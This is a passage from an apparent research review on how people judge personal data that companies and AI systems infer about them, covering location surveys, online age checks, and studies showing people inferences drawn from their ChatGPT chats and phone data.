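Choosing whether to consent is closer to a real decision than rating an ad. *I know even if you don't tell me* (Asthana, Im, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which a total of 877 people answered questions about themselves to get recommendations for public art. Participants learned what the system had inferred from their answers, then chose whether it could use the inferences and whether it could use the answers.

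Participants made more restrictive choices about inferences that were sensitive or wrong, and about the answers that had led to those inferences. They did not treat every inference as off limits, so the results are more about differences between inferences than about a general preference for provided over inferred data.

The restriction on answers complicates Kim and colleagues' comparison. Suppose a recommender asks Leila which local festivals she goes to, and she answers freely. The system then shows her that it has inferred her religion. She refuses to let it use the inference and also withdraws her answer about festivals. That answer is provided data, but she now guards it because she knows what it can reveal. The same thing happened to the interviewee in Zhang and colleagues' study who realised that a smart light's energy data could reveal when someone sleeps.

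If this is how people generally react, the gap between provided and inferred data depends partly on when researchers ask. People who rate an answer before they know what it reveals will probably see it as harmless and the inference as much worse. People who rate it afterwards will see less of a difference, because they will have shifted some of their objection from the inference to the answer. This problem didn't affect Kim and colleagues' first study, because a person's stated gender and inferred gender are the same fact and neither is inferred from the other.

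People also object to inferences that are wrong. If a system infers that Leila belongs to a religion she has nothing to do with, she may refuse to let it use the conclusion because she doesn't want it to treat her as someone she isn't, even though it has exposed no secret. A test can't fairly compare this inference with the same information given directly, because she would never have given it. A test that uses only true facts therefore misses one of the reasons people restrict inferences.

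Accurate inferences don't always make people more comfortable, however. In research on ads, *Sensitive Inferences in Targeted Advertising* reports that people were sometimes more comfortable when the topic was relevant to them and sometimes less. Perhaps someone who likes hiking welcomes an ad for boots, while someone with a gambling problem finds a relevant ad the most upsetting kind. If so, the inferences people would least like a company to make include some accurate ones.

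### Coordinates and places

Location is a useful case because the data and the inference are so close. A phone's coordinates are observed data, while the name of the building at those coordinates is a conclusion about where a person was. To study how much this difference matters, Martin and Nissenbaum (2020), in *What Is It About Location?*, showed people short scenarios about companies and public bodies that collect location data. People rated whether each one was OK on a slider from −100 (definitely not OK) to +100 (definitely OK).

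In one survey, about 300 people each rated 20 scenarios. Some scenarios mentioned only location data, such as the FBI acquiring it from a mobile phone's signal. In others, the FBI also used the data "to figure out if a person was at" a particular place, such as a liquor store. Naming a place lowered the acceptability rating from about +30 to about +12 for the FBI, and from +38 to +14 for city emergency services. When the data came from a mapping app, the rating fell from +25 to −7, which moved it from acceptable to unacceptable.

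The precision of the location doesn't seem to explain people's reactions. In Martin and Nissenbaum's pilot study, people gave the same ratings whether a scenario mentioned "GPS" or "location". Giving a street address or a city, which are less exact than coordinates, improved the ratings by only 6 to 8 points on the 200-point scale. Naming a place changed the ratings more than giving only the city did.

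The two scenarios differ in more than the information, though. The shorter one leaves out why the FBI wants the data, and people may have pictured a search for a missing person or a fugitive. The longer one adds a rather petty purpose, checking whether a person went to a liquor store. A fair test would give the same purpose in both versions.

In their main study, Martin and Nissenbaum drew participants from a panel designed to represent the US population and gave each person one of three surveys. The first described who collected the location data, how they got it, and the place they were checking. The second added how long the tracking lasted. The third added an explicit inference tied to the place, such as whether someone at a liquor store has a drinking problem or someone at a medical clinic has a chronic illness. Between 435 and 483 people completed each survey.

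| Who collects the data | Place only | Place and duration | Place, duration and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The FBI | −0.04 | −11.20 | −35.67 |
| A commercial service such as Yelp | −47.14 | −46.09 | −46.80 |
| All collectors combined | −28.66 | −35.96 | −46.16 |

The inference made a large difference to how people judged the FBI and almost none to how they judged a commercial service. People rated commercial data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal data, at about −50 with or without it. That is well above the bottom of the scale, so people could have rated the companies lower if the inference had bothered them more. They may have assumed that a company collecting location data would draw conclusions from it anyway, in which case mentioning the conclusion told them nothing new. Whether a study found that inference matters would therefore have depended on whether it asked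 about the FBI or about companies.

Naming an inference also nearly eliminated the effect of tracking duration. In scenarios that didn't name one, people gave lower ratings the longer the tracking went on. Martin and Nissenbaum take this to mean that people worry about long tracking mainly because of what it would allow someone to infer.

Martin and Nissenbaum's participants rated scenarios that ended in a conclusion about a chronic illness or a drinking problem no lower than those that ended in a conclusion about who someone's friends are or how susceptible they are to shoe ads. Only conclusions about voting and attending protests scored noticeably lower. This doesn't fit well with the idea that people object to an inference because the fact is sensitive. But Asthana and colleagues' participants did treat sensitive inferences differently. The most likely explanation is that they were judging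 conclusions about themselves, while Martin and Nissenbaum's participants were rating 30 scenarios about "a person" and may not have thought hard about each one. In the pilot study, people gave ratings about eight points lower when a scenario was about "you" than when it was about someone else, so the main study may also understate how much people would object on their own behalf.

The surveys can show that people object more when someone turns location data into knowledge about a person. But none of the scenarios had the person tell the FBI where they had been, so the surveys didn't test whether people would mind that knowledge less if the person had volunteered it.

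### When people have more reason to guard provided data

Online age checks show how the preference could reverse. A website that has to keep children out can ask for an identity document, or it can estimate a visitor's age, for example from a selfie. Under the terms used here, the document is provided data and the estimated age is an inference. (The selfie is provided data too, so a visitor who chooses the estimate still has to hand something over.)

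People don't always prefer to give a fact directly, because the document that proves their age contains far more than the website needs. A driving licence shows a name, a photograph, a date of birth, usually an address, and a number that a criminal could use to impersonate its owner. From an estimate based on the visitor's face, the website learns only that the visitor is probably over 18. Anyone who wants to visit a site without giving their name has a good reason to choose the estimate, even if they would rather companies didn't draw conclusions from their face.

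Stored documents can be exposed in a breach. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that an attack on one of its contractors may have exposed photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs, which people had submitted to appeal decisions about their age. When Australia set a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts, from December 2025, it barred platforms from making government ID the only way to prove age. These examples show why someone might guard a document more closely than an age estimate, but they don't measure how many people do. A visitor's choice between the two would also depend on how long each takes and whether they have a document to hand.

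The smart home ratings contain a similar reversal, since respondents in Zhang and colleagues' survey saw more risk in payment details than in the layout of their home. Someone can use another person's card number or identity documents to act in that person's name, for example by opening a bank account, but can't do so with only an inferred age, gender or relationship status.

This doesn't contradict Kim and colleagues' first study, because an age check doesn't compare the same fact from two sources. A matching comparison would be between a visitor typing in her date of birth and a website inferring it, and based on their results, most people would probably rather type it. But websites can't rely on a typed date, because a 13-year-old can enter a false one. The date is only useful with proof, which reveals more than the inference does.

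A service that infers people's ages may still ask some of them for ID. In August 2025 YouTube began estimating the ages of some American users from signals such as the videos they search for and watch. An adult whom the system wrongly takes for a teenager has to provide a government ID, a credit card or a selfie to correct the mistake, so she never gets to choose between having her age inferred and providing it herself.

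## How do people react when they are shown what an AI has inferred about them?

The ad and location experiments asked people about inferences a company might draw. In two 2026 studies, participants instead judged inferences that AI models had drawn about them minutes earlier from their own chats or phones. They were comfortable with most of these inferences, and wrong ones bothered them more often than accurate ones.

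### Where the inferences came from

Monteiro and colleagues' tool, the Reflective Layer, read up to 100 recent conversations from each of the 18 participants, all regular ChatGPT users. It read at most four messages per conversation, taken from the start and end, where people usually say what they want and how it turned out. It drew about 410 inferences per person from an average of 208 messages, or roughly two per message. For instance, if someone's messages show that they work as a software engineer at Google, the tool might infer that they earn between $180,000 and $250,000 a year.

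Participants could not rate 410 inferences in one session, so each rated 12. The tool sorted the inferences into six categories: identity, psychological traits, interests, habits, relationships and goals. After browsing for about 15 minutes, participants picked one inference from each category that stood out to them. From each category, the tool then added the remaining inference it had scored as most sensitive. One person had only one inference about relationships, so participants rated 215 inferences in total. About half the ratings therefore concern inferences that a model chose because they seemed likely to be private or unexpected.

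Radway and colleagues recruited 465 phone owners through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, recruiting iPhone and Android users equally. Their app, PRIVA-SEE, looked for revealing material by favouring screenshots, pictures taken far from home, and photos in folders with words like "private" or "secret" in their names. AI models drafted inferences, and a final step chose the five for each person that seemed most sensitive, specific and accurate. About a quarter of the roughly 2,300 inferences were about location, 17% were about money and 8.5% were about medical conditions.

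Participants saw five inferences about themselves, one at a time. They rated how accurate each one was and how comfortable they were with it, and explained both ratings in their own words. Afterwards they saw the model's stated reasoning, such as the calendar entry it had relied on, and rated that too.

### More curiosity than distress

The ChatGPT users gave the inferences an average comfort rating of 3.97 out of 5. After rating all 12, they scored how strongly they felt each of ten emotions, also from 1 to 5. The average was 4.33 for "interested", 1.72 for "afraid" and 1.67 for "upset". One participant compared the experience to reading a journal, because the tool had picked out patterns they hadn't noticed in their own chat logs.

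Some participants reacted much more strongly. Of the 18, 14 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. One woman saw an inference about her perseverance under strain, which the tool had drawn from her chats about caregiving and a heavy course load. It brought back memories of that time, and she was taken aback to have "shared this much with... OpenAI". Afterwards she said she was both interested and distressed, and attributed the distress to that one inference. She was upset partly about the data she had provided, because the inference reminded her how much she had written in those chats.

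The phone owners were somewhat less comfortable than the ChatGPT users. Their five comfort ratings totaled 17.3 out of 25 on average, or about 3.5 per inference. Accuracy probably explains some of the gap, since the ChatGPT users rated 77% of their inferences as accurate, while the phone owners rated about two-thirds of theirs as accurate or somewhat accurate.

People were even calmer about guesses based only on their names. In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026), 303 EU residents entered their full names and chose which personal details OpenAI's GPT-4o should guess. They considered only 4% of the guesses a privacy violation, and 68% of participants said they felt neutral about the results.

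But they had mostly asked about things like gender, native language and eye colour. Fewer than 3% chose medical conditions or phone numbers, which were among the details that worried people most in an earlier survey by the same researchers. Even so, 72% wanted some control over what models associate with their names, so people can be calm about a guess and still want to be able to change it.

### Inferences that were both intrusive and surprising

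In the ChatGPT study, participants felt the most discomfort about inferences that were both intrusive and surprising. They rated how far they agreed that an inference felt like a violation of their personal boundaries (intrusiveness) and that they hadn't expected the system to make it (surprise).

| How participants rated the inference | Number of inferences | Average comfort (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
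| Neither intrusive nor surprising | 82 | 4.82 |
| Intrusive but not surprising | 12 | 3.17 |
| Both intrusive and surprising | 23 | 1.74 |

The other 98 inferences had middling ratings or were surprising without being intrusive. Among the intrusive inferences, those that people had expected scored about 1.4 points higher than those they hadn't. This is a small sample, however, since participants found only 35 of the 215 inferences clearly intrusive.

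In a statistical model that included ratings of both surprise and intrusiveness, each predicted lower comfort. This doesn't mean that the two together reduce comfort by more than the sum of their separate effects. The link between intrusiveness and discomfort is nearly true by definition, because few people would say they were comfortable with something that violated their boundaries. The link with surprise is more informative, because a person can easily be both surprised and pleased.

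Monteiro and colleagues call the inferences that were both intrusive and surprising the "creepy corner". Participants objected less to what the system had inferred in these cases than to how it could have inferred it, a concern that 15 of the 18 raised. When one woman read that she might be socially isolated, she said, "Oh, my God, it knows". She hadn't expected the system to reach that conclusion from her chats, though she didn't think it was wrong or regret anything she had typed. Other participants wondered what else the system could infer and how long it would keep the results.

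Wang and Feamster (2026), in *Beyond PII*, asked 240 US participants to judge what a language model could infer from short pieces of text. The participants did only a little better than chance.

### Wrong inferences

The ChatGPT users were uncomfortable with 22 of the about 34 inferences they rated as inaccurate, and with 15 of the 166 they rated as accurate. An inaccurate inference was about seven times as likely as an accurate one to make them uncomfortable.

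Many mistakes came from treating everything in a chat as a statement about the user. One participant pasted in a job description while applying for the job, and the tool assumed that a detail in it described the participant. It inferred a habit from another participant's single request. Some participants found inferences based on messages that someone else typed into a shared account.

Radway and colleagues found that people were more comfortable with accurate inferences than with wrong ones, whereas earlier research on ad profiles had suggested that people would find accurate inferences creepy and be relieved by wrong ones. Participants were comfortable with 66% of the inferences they rated accurate, but with only 27% of those they rated extremely inaccurate. Still, the overall correlation between accuracy and comfort was weak (0.26), so accuracy explains only a small part of how people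 felt.

About a third of the mistakes that phone owners described were wrong assumptions about income, which could happen when the model took a wealthy neighbourhood as a sign that the person was wealthy. About 12% of the mistakes were inferences that were true of someone else. One model inferred that a participant had a personal connection to a horse, but the photos showed the participant's daughter beside it.

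Some participants worried about what others might do with false information. One, whose income the model had overestimated, didn't want the tax authorities or a burglar to make the same mistake. Another was happy for people to think they had a high income. In *The Neighborhood*, Yu, Símon and Wilson (2026) gave 218 people AI-written profiles based on a few minutes' use of a simulated social network. Several were pleased that the model had guessed they were younger than they were.

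### Accurate inferences that went too far

The ChatGPT users rated 166 inferences accurate but thought 23 of them were not useful for the system to know. Monteiro and colleagues call this an overstep, and 17 of the 18 participants described at least one.

The most common reason, which 12 participants gave, was that the inference went beyond the part of their life they used ChatGPT for. One used it mainly for work and saw no need for it to remember anything about family or emotions. Nine questioned whether the system needed the information at all. For example, one woman accepted that the tool was right about how she plans things but couldn't see "why it would want to know that".

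Five participants said the subject was too sensitive. One was uneasy about an inference from legal records related to gender identity because of the political climate. Another didn't want anyone to learn what was new in their unpublished research, a kind of information that few lists of sensitive data would include.

Sensitivity was the main reason the phone owners gave for their reactions. When they were uncomfortable with an accurate inference, they said in 65% of their written explanations that the information was sensitive or private. When they were comfortable with one, they said in 41% that it wasn't, sometimes adding that it was obvious or already public. One participant said there was "nothing private about" an inference about their job. Another, whose data suggested a link to addiction recovery, worried about exposing other people in their life who were in recovery.

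The studies probably differ because participants were judging different things. The ChatGPT users were thinking about a service they would keep using, and the survey asked whether each inference would be valuable for ChatGPT to have. The phone owners were using an app that gave them only the inferences and that they would delete after the study, so they had little reason to think about whether the information was useful.

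### Who may use the inference

The ChatGPT users also rated how comfortable they were with the AI platform using each inference to improve future conversations, with advertisers using it to show relevant ads, and with other tools and services using it to act for the user, such as by drafting an email or scheduling an appointment. The question about advertisers was realistic, because OpenAI has introduced ads in ChatGPT that draw on the conversation.

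| Who uses the inference | All inferences | About interests | About relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI platform | 3.75 | 4.17 | 3.11 |
| Advertisers | 2.58 | 2.89 | 2.09 |
| Third-party tools that act for the user | 2.34 | 2.61 | 2.03 |

People were least comfortable sharing inferences about relationships and most comfortable sharing inferences about interests, but their comfort depended even more on who used the inference. They were more comfortable with the platform using an inference about their relationships (3.11) than with advertisers using one about their interests (2.89). Even the nine participants with high general concern about privacy gave the platform an average comfort rating of 3.56.

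Participants said they had chosen to deal with the platform and got something in return. One thought help with writing emails was worth the loss of privacy, and said they had "consented and signed away that violation". They had not chosen to deal with advertisers, and some feared that advertisers would exploit weaknesses such as a health condition. With tools that act for the user, participants were more worried about control, and one wanted to check each action, at least at first.

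The low score for these tools is the least reliable of the three. About half the participants found the idea too abstract to distinguish from advertising, and the scores for the tools and for advertising were identical for 137 of the 215 inferences. The survey also paired each recipient with only one purpose, so it can't show, for example, whether people would object to the platform using an inference to sell them things. One participant minded ads less than the thought of the chatbot changing how it talked to them, which only the platform could do.

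The more useful people found an inference, the more comfortable they were with the platform using it, but usefulness had no relationship with their comfort with advertisers using it. Surprise predicted lower comfort with advertisers using the inference but made no significant difference for the platform. Accuracy didn't significantly predict comfort with any of the three once the researchers accounted for the other ratings. Accurate inferences also tended to be useful, so accuracy may matter to people mainly because a wrong inference is no use to them.

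A survey by Tran and colleagues (2025) seems to contradict the finding about recipients. Staufer and Morehouse report that the 300 US ChatGPT users in that survey based their judgements mainly on whether the data was passed on with consent or in anonymised form, and that the recipient made little difference. But Monteiro and colleagues' participants also explained their views largely in terms of consent. They trusted the platform because they had agreed to use it, and several would have allowed an inference to be shared further if asked first. People may therefore treat the platform and third parties differently partly because they have agreed to deal only with the platform.

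### Correcting and restricting inferences

The ChatGPT users wanted two main remedies. If an inference was wrong, they wanted to correct it or have it removed. The woman whose single request ChatGPT had treated as a habit wanted to reply, "chat, you're wrong. Like, I only asked you one time." If an inference was accurate but private, many were content for the system to keep it as long as the system limited who else could use it, which the researchers call restriction.

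Correcting a wrong inference can require a user to provide more data about herself. A system that keeps her original messages would also have to store the correction to avoid repeating the mistake. Similarly, an adult whom YouTube mistakes for a teenager might send it an ID to prove her age.

Some participants also wanted inferences to expire. One thought that something useful in a single chat should be forgotten afterwards. People who review the memories ChatGPT has saved about them have similar complaints, even though many of those entries record what they said. In *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted software development, 14 participants reviewed their saved memories. They found them generally accurate, but several noticed outdated entries or ones from one-off conversations that meant little to them. They were more concerned about privacy and whether ChatGPT should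 keep the entries at all than about accuracy.

Monteiro and colleagues propose showing people each new inference next to the messages behind it, so that they can accept or reject it before the system uses it. Their participants used the messages to tell whether the tool had misread the context or made something up. But the tool drew about two inferences from every message, and few people would want to approve that many each time they asked a question. The researchers acknowledge this burden and suggest restricting some categories, such as relationships, by default while letting people make exceptions.

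### Willingness to share phone data afterwards

The phone owners became less willing to give a social media app their data after they saw the inferences. Radway and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the answers from before and after. From their published coefficients, we calculated how likely a typical participant was to be at least somewhat comfortable giving the app their data, as shown in the table. A typical participant is one who gave the inferences average ratings for accuracy and comfort.

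| Data requested | Before seeing the inferences | After |
|---|---|---|
| Photos | 52% | 26% |
| Calendar and reminders | 41% | 24% |
| Location | 40% | 24% |
| Contacts | 19% | 12% |

Participants were more willing to share photos than any other data at first, and that willingness then fell the most. A camera roll holds screenshots of bank balances and messages, which the app had looked for first, as well as the holiday and pet pictures people often think of. Willingness to share contacts fell the least, though few participants were comfortable sharing them to begin with. The contacts figures are also less reliable, because most of their standard errors are about fifty times smaller than those for the other data, which suggests that the model didn't fit properly.

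The drop was much steeper for people who disliked their inferences. The chance of being comfortable sharing photos fell from 33% to 8% for someone who rated their comfort with the inferences at about 2.6 out of 5, but only from 70% to 58% for someone who rated it at about 4.3. The researchers also write that willingness fell most among people who thought the inferences were accurate, but their coefficients don't support this well, since the effect of accuracy on the change was not statistically significant for photos, calendar or location.

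In response to a final written question, 52% of participants said they would change what they let apps access, and 28% said they wouldn't. About a quarter of those who wouldn't said they were already careful. Thirteen people said they would be more willing to share. Similarly, 57% of Yu and colleagues' participants expected to think more carefully about what they do online.

Not all of this change was a response to inference. More participants wrote that they now better understood what their data contained (21.5%) than wrote that they understood what a company could infer from it (14%). Someone who had forgotten about a photo of their insurance card might stop sharing photos without thinking about inference.

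The study also had no comparison group that provided the same data without seeing any inferences. Some of the drop may come from spending half an hour on a study about privacy, and participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The researchers did not check whether anyone changed their phone's settings.

### Why reactions might be milder or harsher outside a study

Like the smartphone study, the ChatGPT study probably missed some of the people who would be most upset. Its 18 participants were mostly young, lived in the US and rated their familiarity with AI at 4.3 out of 5. Fifteen of them used a chatbot every day. The tool needed a long chat history, so people who avoid telling chatbots much about themselves couldn't take part.

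Yu and colleagues told recruits only that they would be trying out a new social network, and offered them the AI profile afterwards. Forty-four people, about one in six of those who could have had a profile, turned it down, although there was no penalty for refusing. That proportion gives some idea of how many people a study loses before they rate anything if it asks for their data at the start.

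The research setting was also safer than ordinary life. Monteiro and colleagues saw an inference only if the participant chose to share it, and Radway and colleagues deleted the data and inferences after the study. Many of the phone owners wrote that they felt comfortable sharing private data with the researchers. Participants didn't risk a higher insurance quote or an awkward advert on a shared computer. Someone who found the same inferences on a company's server would have more to worry about, especially since the ChatGPT users were much less comfortable with third parties.

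Other features of the studies could have made reactions harsher. Both tools chose sensitive inferences and showed them one after another, while most chatbots use what they infer without announcing it. People might also mind an inference less if they saw it in something useful, such as a recipe that already left out a food they avoid. The phone owners had read warnings that the inferences could be sensitive, which may have led them to look for problems, although warnings can also make inferences less shocking.

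The main comfort questions were vague about who received the inference. One referred to "the system" having made it and the other to an inference "made by AI", so participants may have pictured the research tool, ChatGPT, or no company at all. When Monteiro and colleagues named advertisers as the recipient, average comfort fell by more than a point. If Radway and colleagues had asked how people felt about a social media company making each inference, comfort ratings would probably have been lower too.

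Neither study can show whether people mind inferred data more than provided data, because participants rated only the inferences. Some of the phone app's "inferences" were barely inferences. From a photo of an insurance card, it reported the policy number and the make of the car. Anyone who disliked that was objecting to software reading their card, since the policy number was already in the photo.

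Monteiro and colleagues' tool also held about 550 extracted facts per person, but participants didn't rate them. If they had, the researchers could have compared Alice's comfort with "woke up with a fever again" to her comfort with "may have an ongoing health problem". The second statement reveals more than the first, though, so this comparison would have had the same weakness as the one between Google Assistant requests and the patterns in them.

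## Why would an inference feel like a breach when it rests on data people gave?

Suppose Nadia asks a chatbot for dinner recipes for one, then how to take a name off a lease, then whether a dog can cope with living in two homes. The chatbot infers that she and her partner are separating. She typed everything it relied on, but she may still feel that it found out something she hadn't told it.

An inference about a separation is uncomfortable partly because the subject is sensitive. Sensitivity was the main reason phone owners in Radway and colleagues' study gave for disliking accurate inferences. But Kim and colleagues' participants felt differently about a fact depending on whether they stated it or a company inferred it, so something about the inference itself must add to the discomfort.

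The research suggests five reasons Nadia might see an inference as a breach. She might feel that any conclusion about her belongs to her. She might object that she never decided to tell anyone what the chatbot inferred. She might be startled that the chatbot could work it out, or dislike having software describe her life. Or she might feel that she asked for recipes and the chatbot used her question for something else. She could feel all of these at once, so the most useful evidence comes from cases where only some of the reasons apply.

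### Owning a conclusion

Communication privacy management theory assumes that people regard private information as their property, and Zhang and colleagues extend this assumption to inferences. On their account, the conclusion about the separation belongs to Nadia even though the chatbot produced it, and she expects to decide who else may have it.

People's attitudes toward third parties fit this explanation. In both the home assistant and the ChatGPT studies, participants accepted the company whose product they used more readily than outsiders, as one would expect if they thought they had made that company a co-owner of their data. Zhang and colleagues also cite Sannon and colleagues, who found that people see it as a violation when a chatbot shares their data without permission, much as they would if a person did, particularly when the data reaches advertisers.

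But people own the facts they state as well, so ownership doesn't explain why they would mind an inference more. If Nadia told the chatbot about the separation, that would be her information too, and she would have the same grounds to object if an advertiser got it. The difference is that she would have agreed to share the stated fact but not the inferred one, and once that is taken into account, ownership adds little to the explanation.

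False inferences are a bigger problem for this explanation. If Nadia is only helping a friend move out, there is no separation, and the chatbot holds no private fact that could belong to her. Yet Monteiro and colleagues' participants were uncomfortable with most of the inferences they rated as inaccurate. Saying that people feel they own even false claims about them, much as they care about their reputation, would change the explanation, because a person who cares about her reputation is objecting to how others describe her.

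### Choosing to tell

When people tell someone something, they choose when to say it, whom to tell, how to word it and what to leave out. An inference takes those choices away. Nadia might have planned to tell her sister about the separation first and to call it "some time apart".

The philosophical paper *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships* (Register, Khan and colleagues, 2025) explains why people might care about such inferences. People who control what others know about them can influence how others judge them and what relationships they have with them. They lose that control if an AI system they can't control can infer the information. The paper also discusses "epistemic privilege", Elliott and Soifer's term for the advantage people usually have of knowing more about themselves than others do. It suggests that people may value this privilege for its own sake, in which case losing it would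 bother them even if nobody used the information against them.

If this explanation is right, people should mind a company inferring a fact about them more than they mind telling the company that fact for the same purpose. Kim and colleagues found that they do. People should also mind revealing other things without meaning to. Gómez Ortega and colleagues' interviewees rated recordings that the device made by mistake almost as sensitive as inferences.

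Chatbots are a harder case because users type every word on purpose. Monteiro and colleagues report that their participants knew they had supplied the source material but did not treat each prompt as permission to turn a passing task into a lasting claim about them. Yun, Su and Wang (2026) found something similar in *AI and My Values*. Twenty people chatted for about a month with Day, a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to talk like a good friend, without mentioning values. The researchers then showed each participant a map of the topics they had discussed and an AI model's estimate of what they valued in life.

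One woman said that the chatbot, Day, had seemed like a person but had been "taking notes" in the background, which she called sneaky. She had chosen to chat and knew she was in a study, but she hadn't chosen to give an account of her values. She also felt she had talked too much, so she seems to have blamed her own disclosures as well as the chatbot.

Other people feel that they did choose what to share. For *Making sense of algorithmic profiling* (Büchi, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues, 2021), 292 American Facebook users looked up the interests and categories that Facebook had inferred about them for advertisers. When the researchers asked what data Facebook had, many participants listed things they had posted, clicked or searched for, and one answered "Whatever I choose to let it have". Someone who thinks of every click as a choice has less reason to feel that Facebook learned something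 without being told.

People have few opportunities to refuse an inference. Radway and colleagues point out that when an Android app requests access to someone's calendar, the consent screen names the data but not the reason for wanting it. iPhones require the developer to give a reason. Neither phone's consent screen asks whether the app may infer that the owner is pregnant. Careful wording doesn't help much either. Wang and Feamster tested whether people could rewrite harmless-looking texts to stop a language model from inferring private attributes, and Monteiro and colleagues cite the study as evidence that people struggle to do this.

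This explanation is too broad. Participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study had not chosen to disclose any of the inferences they saw, yet they were comfortable with most of them. The lack of choice may bother people only when they would have hesitated to share the information. Nadia probably wouldn't mind if the chatbot concluded from the same messages that she rents her home.

### Surprise and creepiness

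People also have expectations about what a system can work out, and an inference that exceeds those expectations may shock them. In *'That's Not Me'*, Hautea, Munasinghe and Rader (2020) studied surprise as a sign of the gap between what platforms can infer and what users believe is possible.

The same researchers found a likely cause of the gap in another 2020 study, *I Have a Narrow Thought Process*. They showed people what Facebook and Google had inferred about them, and people judged these inferences against what they remembered doing on the platform. When an inference seemed implausible, people decided that it was really about a relative, was out of date, or would fit anyone with similar demographics. They thought some inferences had nothing to do with them at all. Nadia remembers asking about a lease and a dog but doesn't remember mentioning a separation, so the conclusion seems unrelated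 to anything she said.

When people can't see where an inference came from, they may guess at something worse. Only 21% of Büchi and colleagues' participants had ever opened the Facebook page that listed their interests, and 13% the page that listed their categories. One thought some of the interests looked as if Facebook had taken them from private conversations. Another was sure Facebook listened through the phone, because ads kept appearing for things they had just discussed with their husband.

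People often call this experience "creepy". The feeling is vaguer than anger or fear, because a person can find a system creepy without being able to say what harm it has done. Monteiro and colleagues use the word for inferences that are both intrusive and surprising, which made participants wonder how the system could have known. The Facebook users who were unpleasantly surprised also described feeling uncertain, mistrustful and powerless. So creepiness seems to involve both disliking what the system has done and not knowing what else it can do.

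Accuracy is usually part of the reason too. Warshaw and colleagues (2015), in *Can an algorithm know the "real you"?*, showed people profiles of their personality and values that software had derived from their social media posts. Participants found the profiles "creepily accurate". An inaccurate guess doesn't have this effect, because it gives people no reason to think the software can detect more than it should.

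Surprise doesn't fully explain why inferences bother people, because people sometimes object to inferences they expected. Monteiro and colleagues' participants were mildly uneasy about the few inferences they found intrusive but unsurprising. Martin and Nissenbaum's participants objected strongly to commercial tracking even when the scenario mentioned no inference. If that was because they assumed companies would draw inferences anyway, expecting the inferences didn't make them acceptable.

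Surprise can also be pleasant. One of Yun and colleagues' participants was impressed that the map connected parts of their life in ways they hadn't noticed while chatting. Sometimes people find less than they feared. Farke, Balash and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Connecting Online Activities to Advertising Inferences Impact Privacy Perceptions?*, describe earlier research in which people became less concerned about data collection after looking at My Activity, the page where Google shows users data it has collected about them. Many of the Facebook users were underwhelmed because they had thought Facebook knew everything, but found a list of interests that seemed crude or out of date.

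Surprise therefore seems to make an unwelcome inference worse, but it doesn't determine whether the inference is unwelcome.

### Being described

Many inferences are judgements about what a person is like, such as "may be socially isolated", rather than reports of an event, such as "woke up with a fever". Register and colleagues argue that people have an interest in how others interpret them and in how they interpret themselves. These interests are connected because seeing oneself through someone else's eyes can force a person to face a description she would otherwise have avoided.

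Another philosophical argument, in *Social Media Profiling Continues to Partake in the Development*, is that personal identity is always open to dispute, and that a profile fixes it in terms a computer can process. Nadia may not have decided whether she is separating, and might have asked about the lease to find out what leaving would involve. If so, the chatbot's conclusion settles a question she is still thinking about.

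If this is what bothers people, they should object even when the system reveals nothing new. *Rewriting the Self* (2026) describes such a case, in which people wrote about their feelings and an AI system rewrote the text from a more positive perspective. The system had only their own words to work from, but they thought the positive version misrepresented them when it contradicted their feelings. One complained that it was "twisting my words". The same participant said they didn't care what an AI thinks, because it doesn't think, and many others treated the rewritten text as outside advice. So a description probably hurts more when the person takes it seriously or feels that it was written in their name.

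We would also expect people to mind wrong descriptions more than right ones. This fits the ChatGPT study, where one participant objected to an inference that gave them a different name. In Yun and colleagues' study, some errors came from what people hadn't mentioned. The model estimated that one man cared little about his country's security, scoring him 2 out of 6 where he had scored himself 5, because the subject had never come up in his chats. When he read the explanation, he began to agree with the model. "Wait, this one is really true," he said. A persuasive wrong description may change what someone believes about themselves, as well as annoy them.

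According to Good Times' *You Are What You Post*, Warshaw and colleagues' 18 participants also deferred to the software. They could edit their profiles but felt unqualified to make significant changes because they trusted the "expert" algorithm. This was in 2015, when the method consisted largely of sorting words into categories.

People defend their own view more when they can check the evidence. In *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*, Shang, Cutrell, Marshall and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer a 92-item questionnaire about the communication style of each of 20 employees at one organisation, using 90 days of their meeting transcripts and messages. The employees answered the same questionnaire about themselves. The model's score matched the employee's on fewer than a quarter of the items, and the two scores differed by an average of 1.39 points on a five-point scale.

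Participants then reviewed the model's rating of each trait alongside quotations from their own conversations. The table shows their decisions in 411 reviews.

| Participant's decision | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Agreed with the model from the start | 141 |
| Kept their own rating and rejected the model's | 142 |
| Settled on something in between | 42 |
| Adopted the model's rating | 31 |
| Unclear | 55 |

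When participants disagreed with the model, they kept their own rating about two-thirds of the time. Some of the descriptions they rejected were probably flattering, since the model tended to overrate desirable traits such as being precise. One participant agreed with the model that they communicated in a structured way at work, but said this was "not really who I am", only how they wanted to come across.

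But these participants mostly liked their profiles. One thought the model understood their personality at work better than they did, and called this "delightful". The software ran on their own laptops, they could see why it had reached each conclusion, and no advertiser was involved. So people may enjoy being described when they have some control over the result.

The Facebook study is harder to reconcile with this explanation. Some people, including a white woman listed as a black man, were amused when Facebook put them in the wrong categories. They were more concerned when the categories were right. Facebook's categories were blunt labels for choosing ads. The inferences in the ChatGPT study were sentences about people's personalities, relationships and goals, which a chatbot might use in later conversations. People may find it easier to laugh at a mistake when it can't do them much harm.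 Büchi and colleagues say it is unclear whether people would react the same way if a wrong category had cost them a service or a loan.

People may also mind a bad description without feeling that it invades their privacy. *Adding Insult to Algorithm* examined how unflattering targeted ads affect people's self-image, and found that concern about online privacy did not depend on whether an ad was flattering. This suggests that someone who objects to a wrong inference may be complaining about an insult or a mistake, which researchers who record only discomfort will count as a privacy objection.

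### Information in the wrong setting

Contextual integrity explains the discomfort in terms of broken norms. Nadia asked a chatbot to suggest dinners. If it uses her question to keep a record of her relationship, it has moved the information out of the setting in which she gave it.

Register and colleagues illustrate the theory with a doctor who can read minds. A patient would normally accept that her doctor should know about her health, so the recipient and purpose are both appropriate. But the doctor breaks a norm, because patients expect to share information willingly and this doctor can learn it without being told. Register and colleagues consider an AI system with strong powers of inference a similar change, because it brings in kinds of information that the setting didn't include before.

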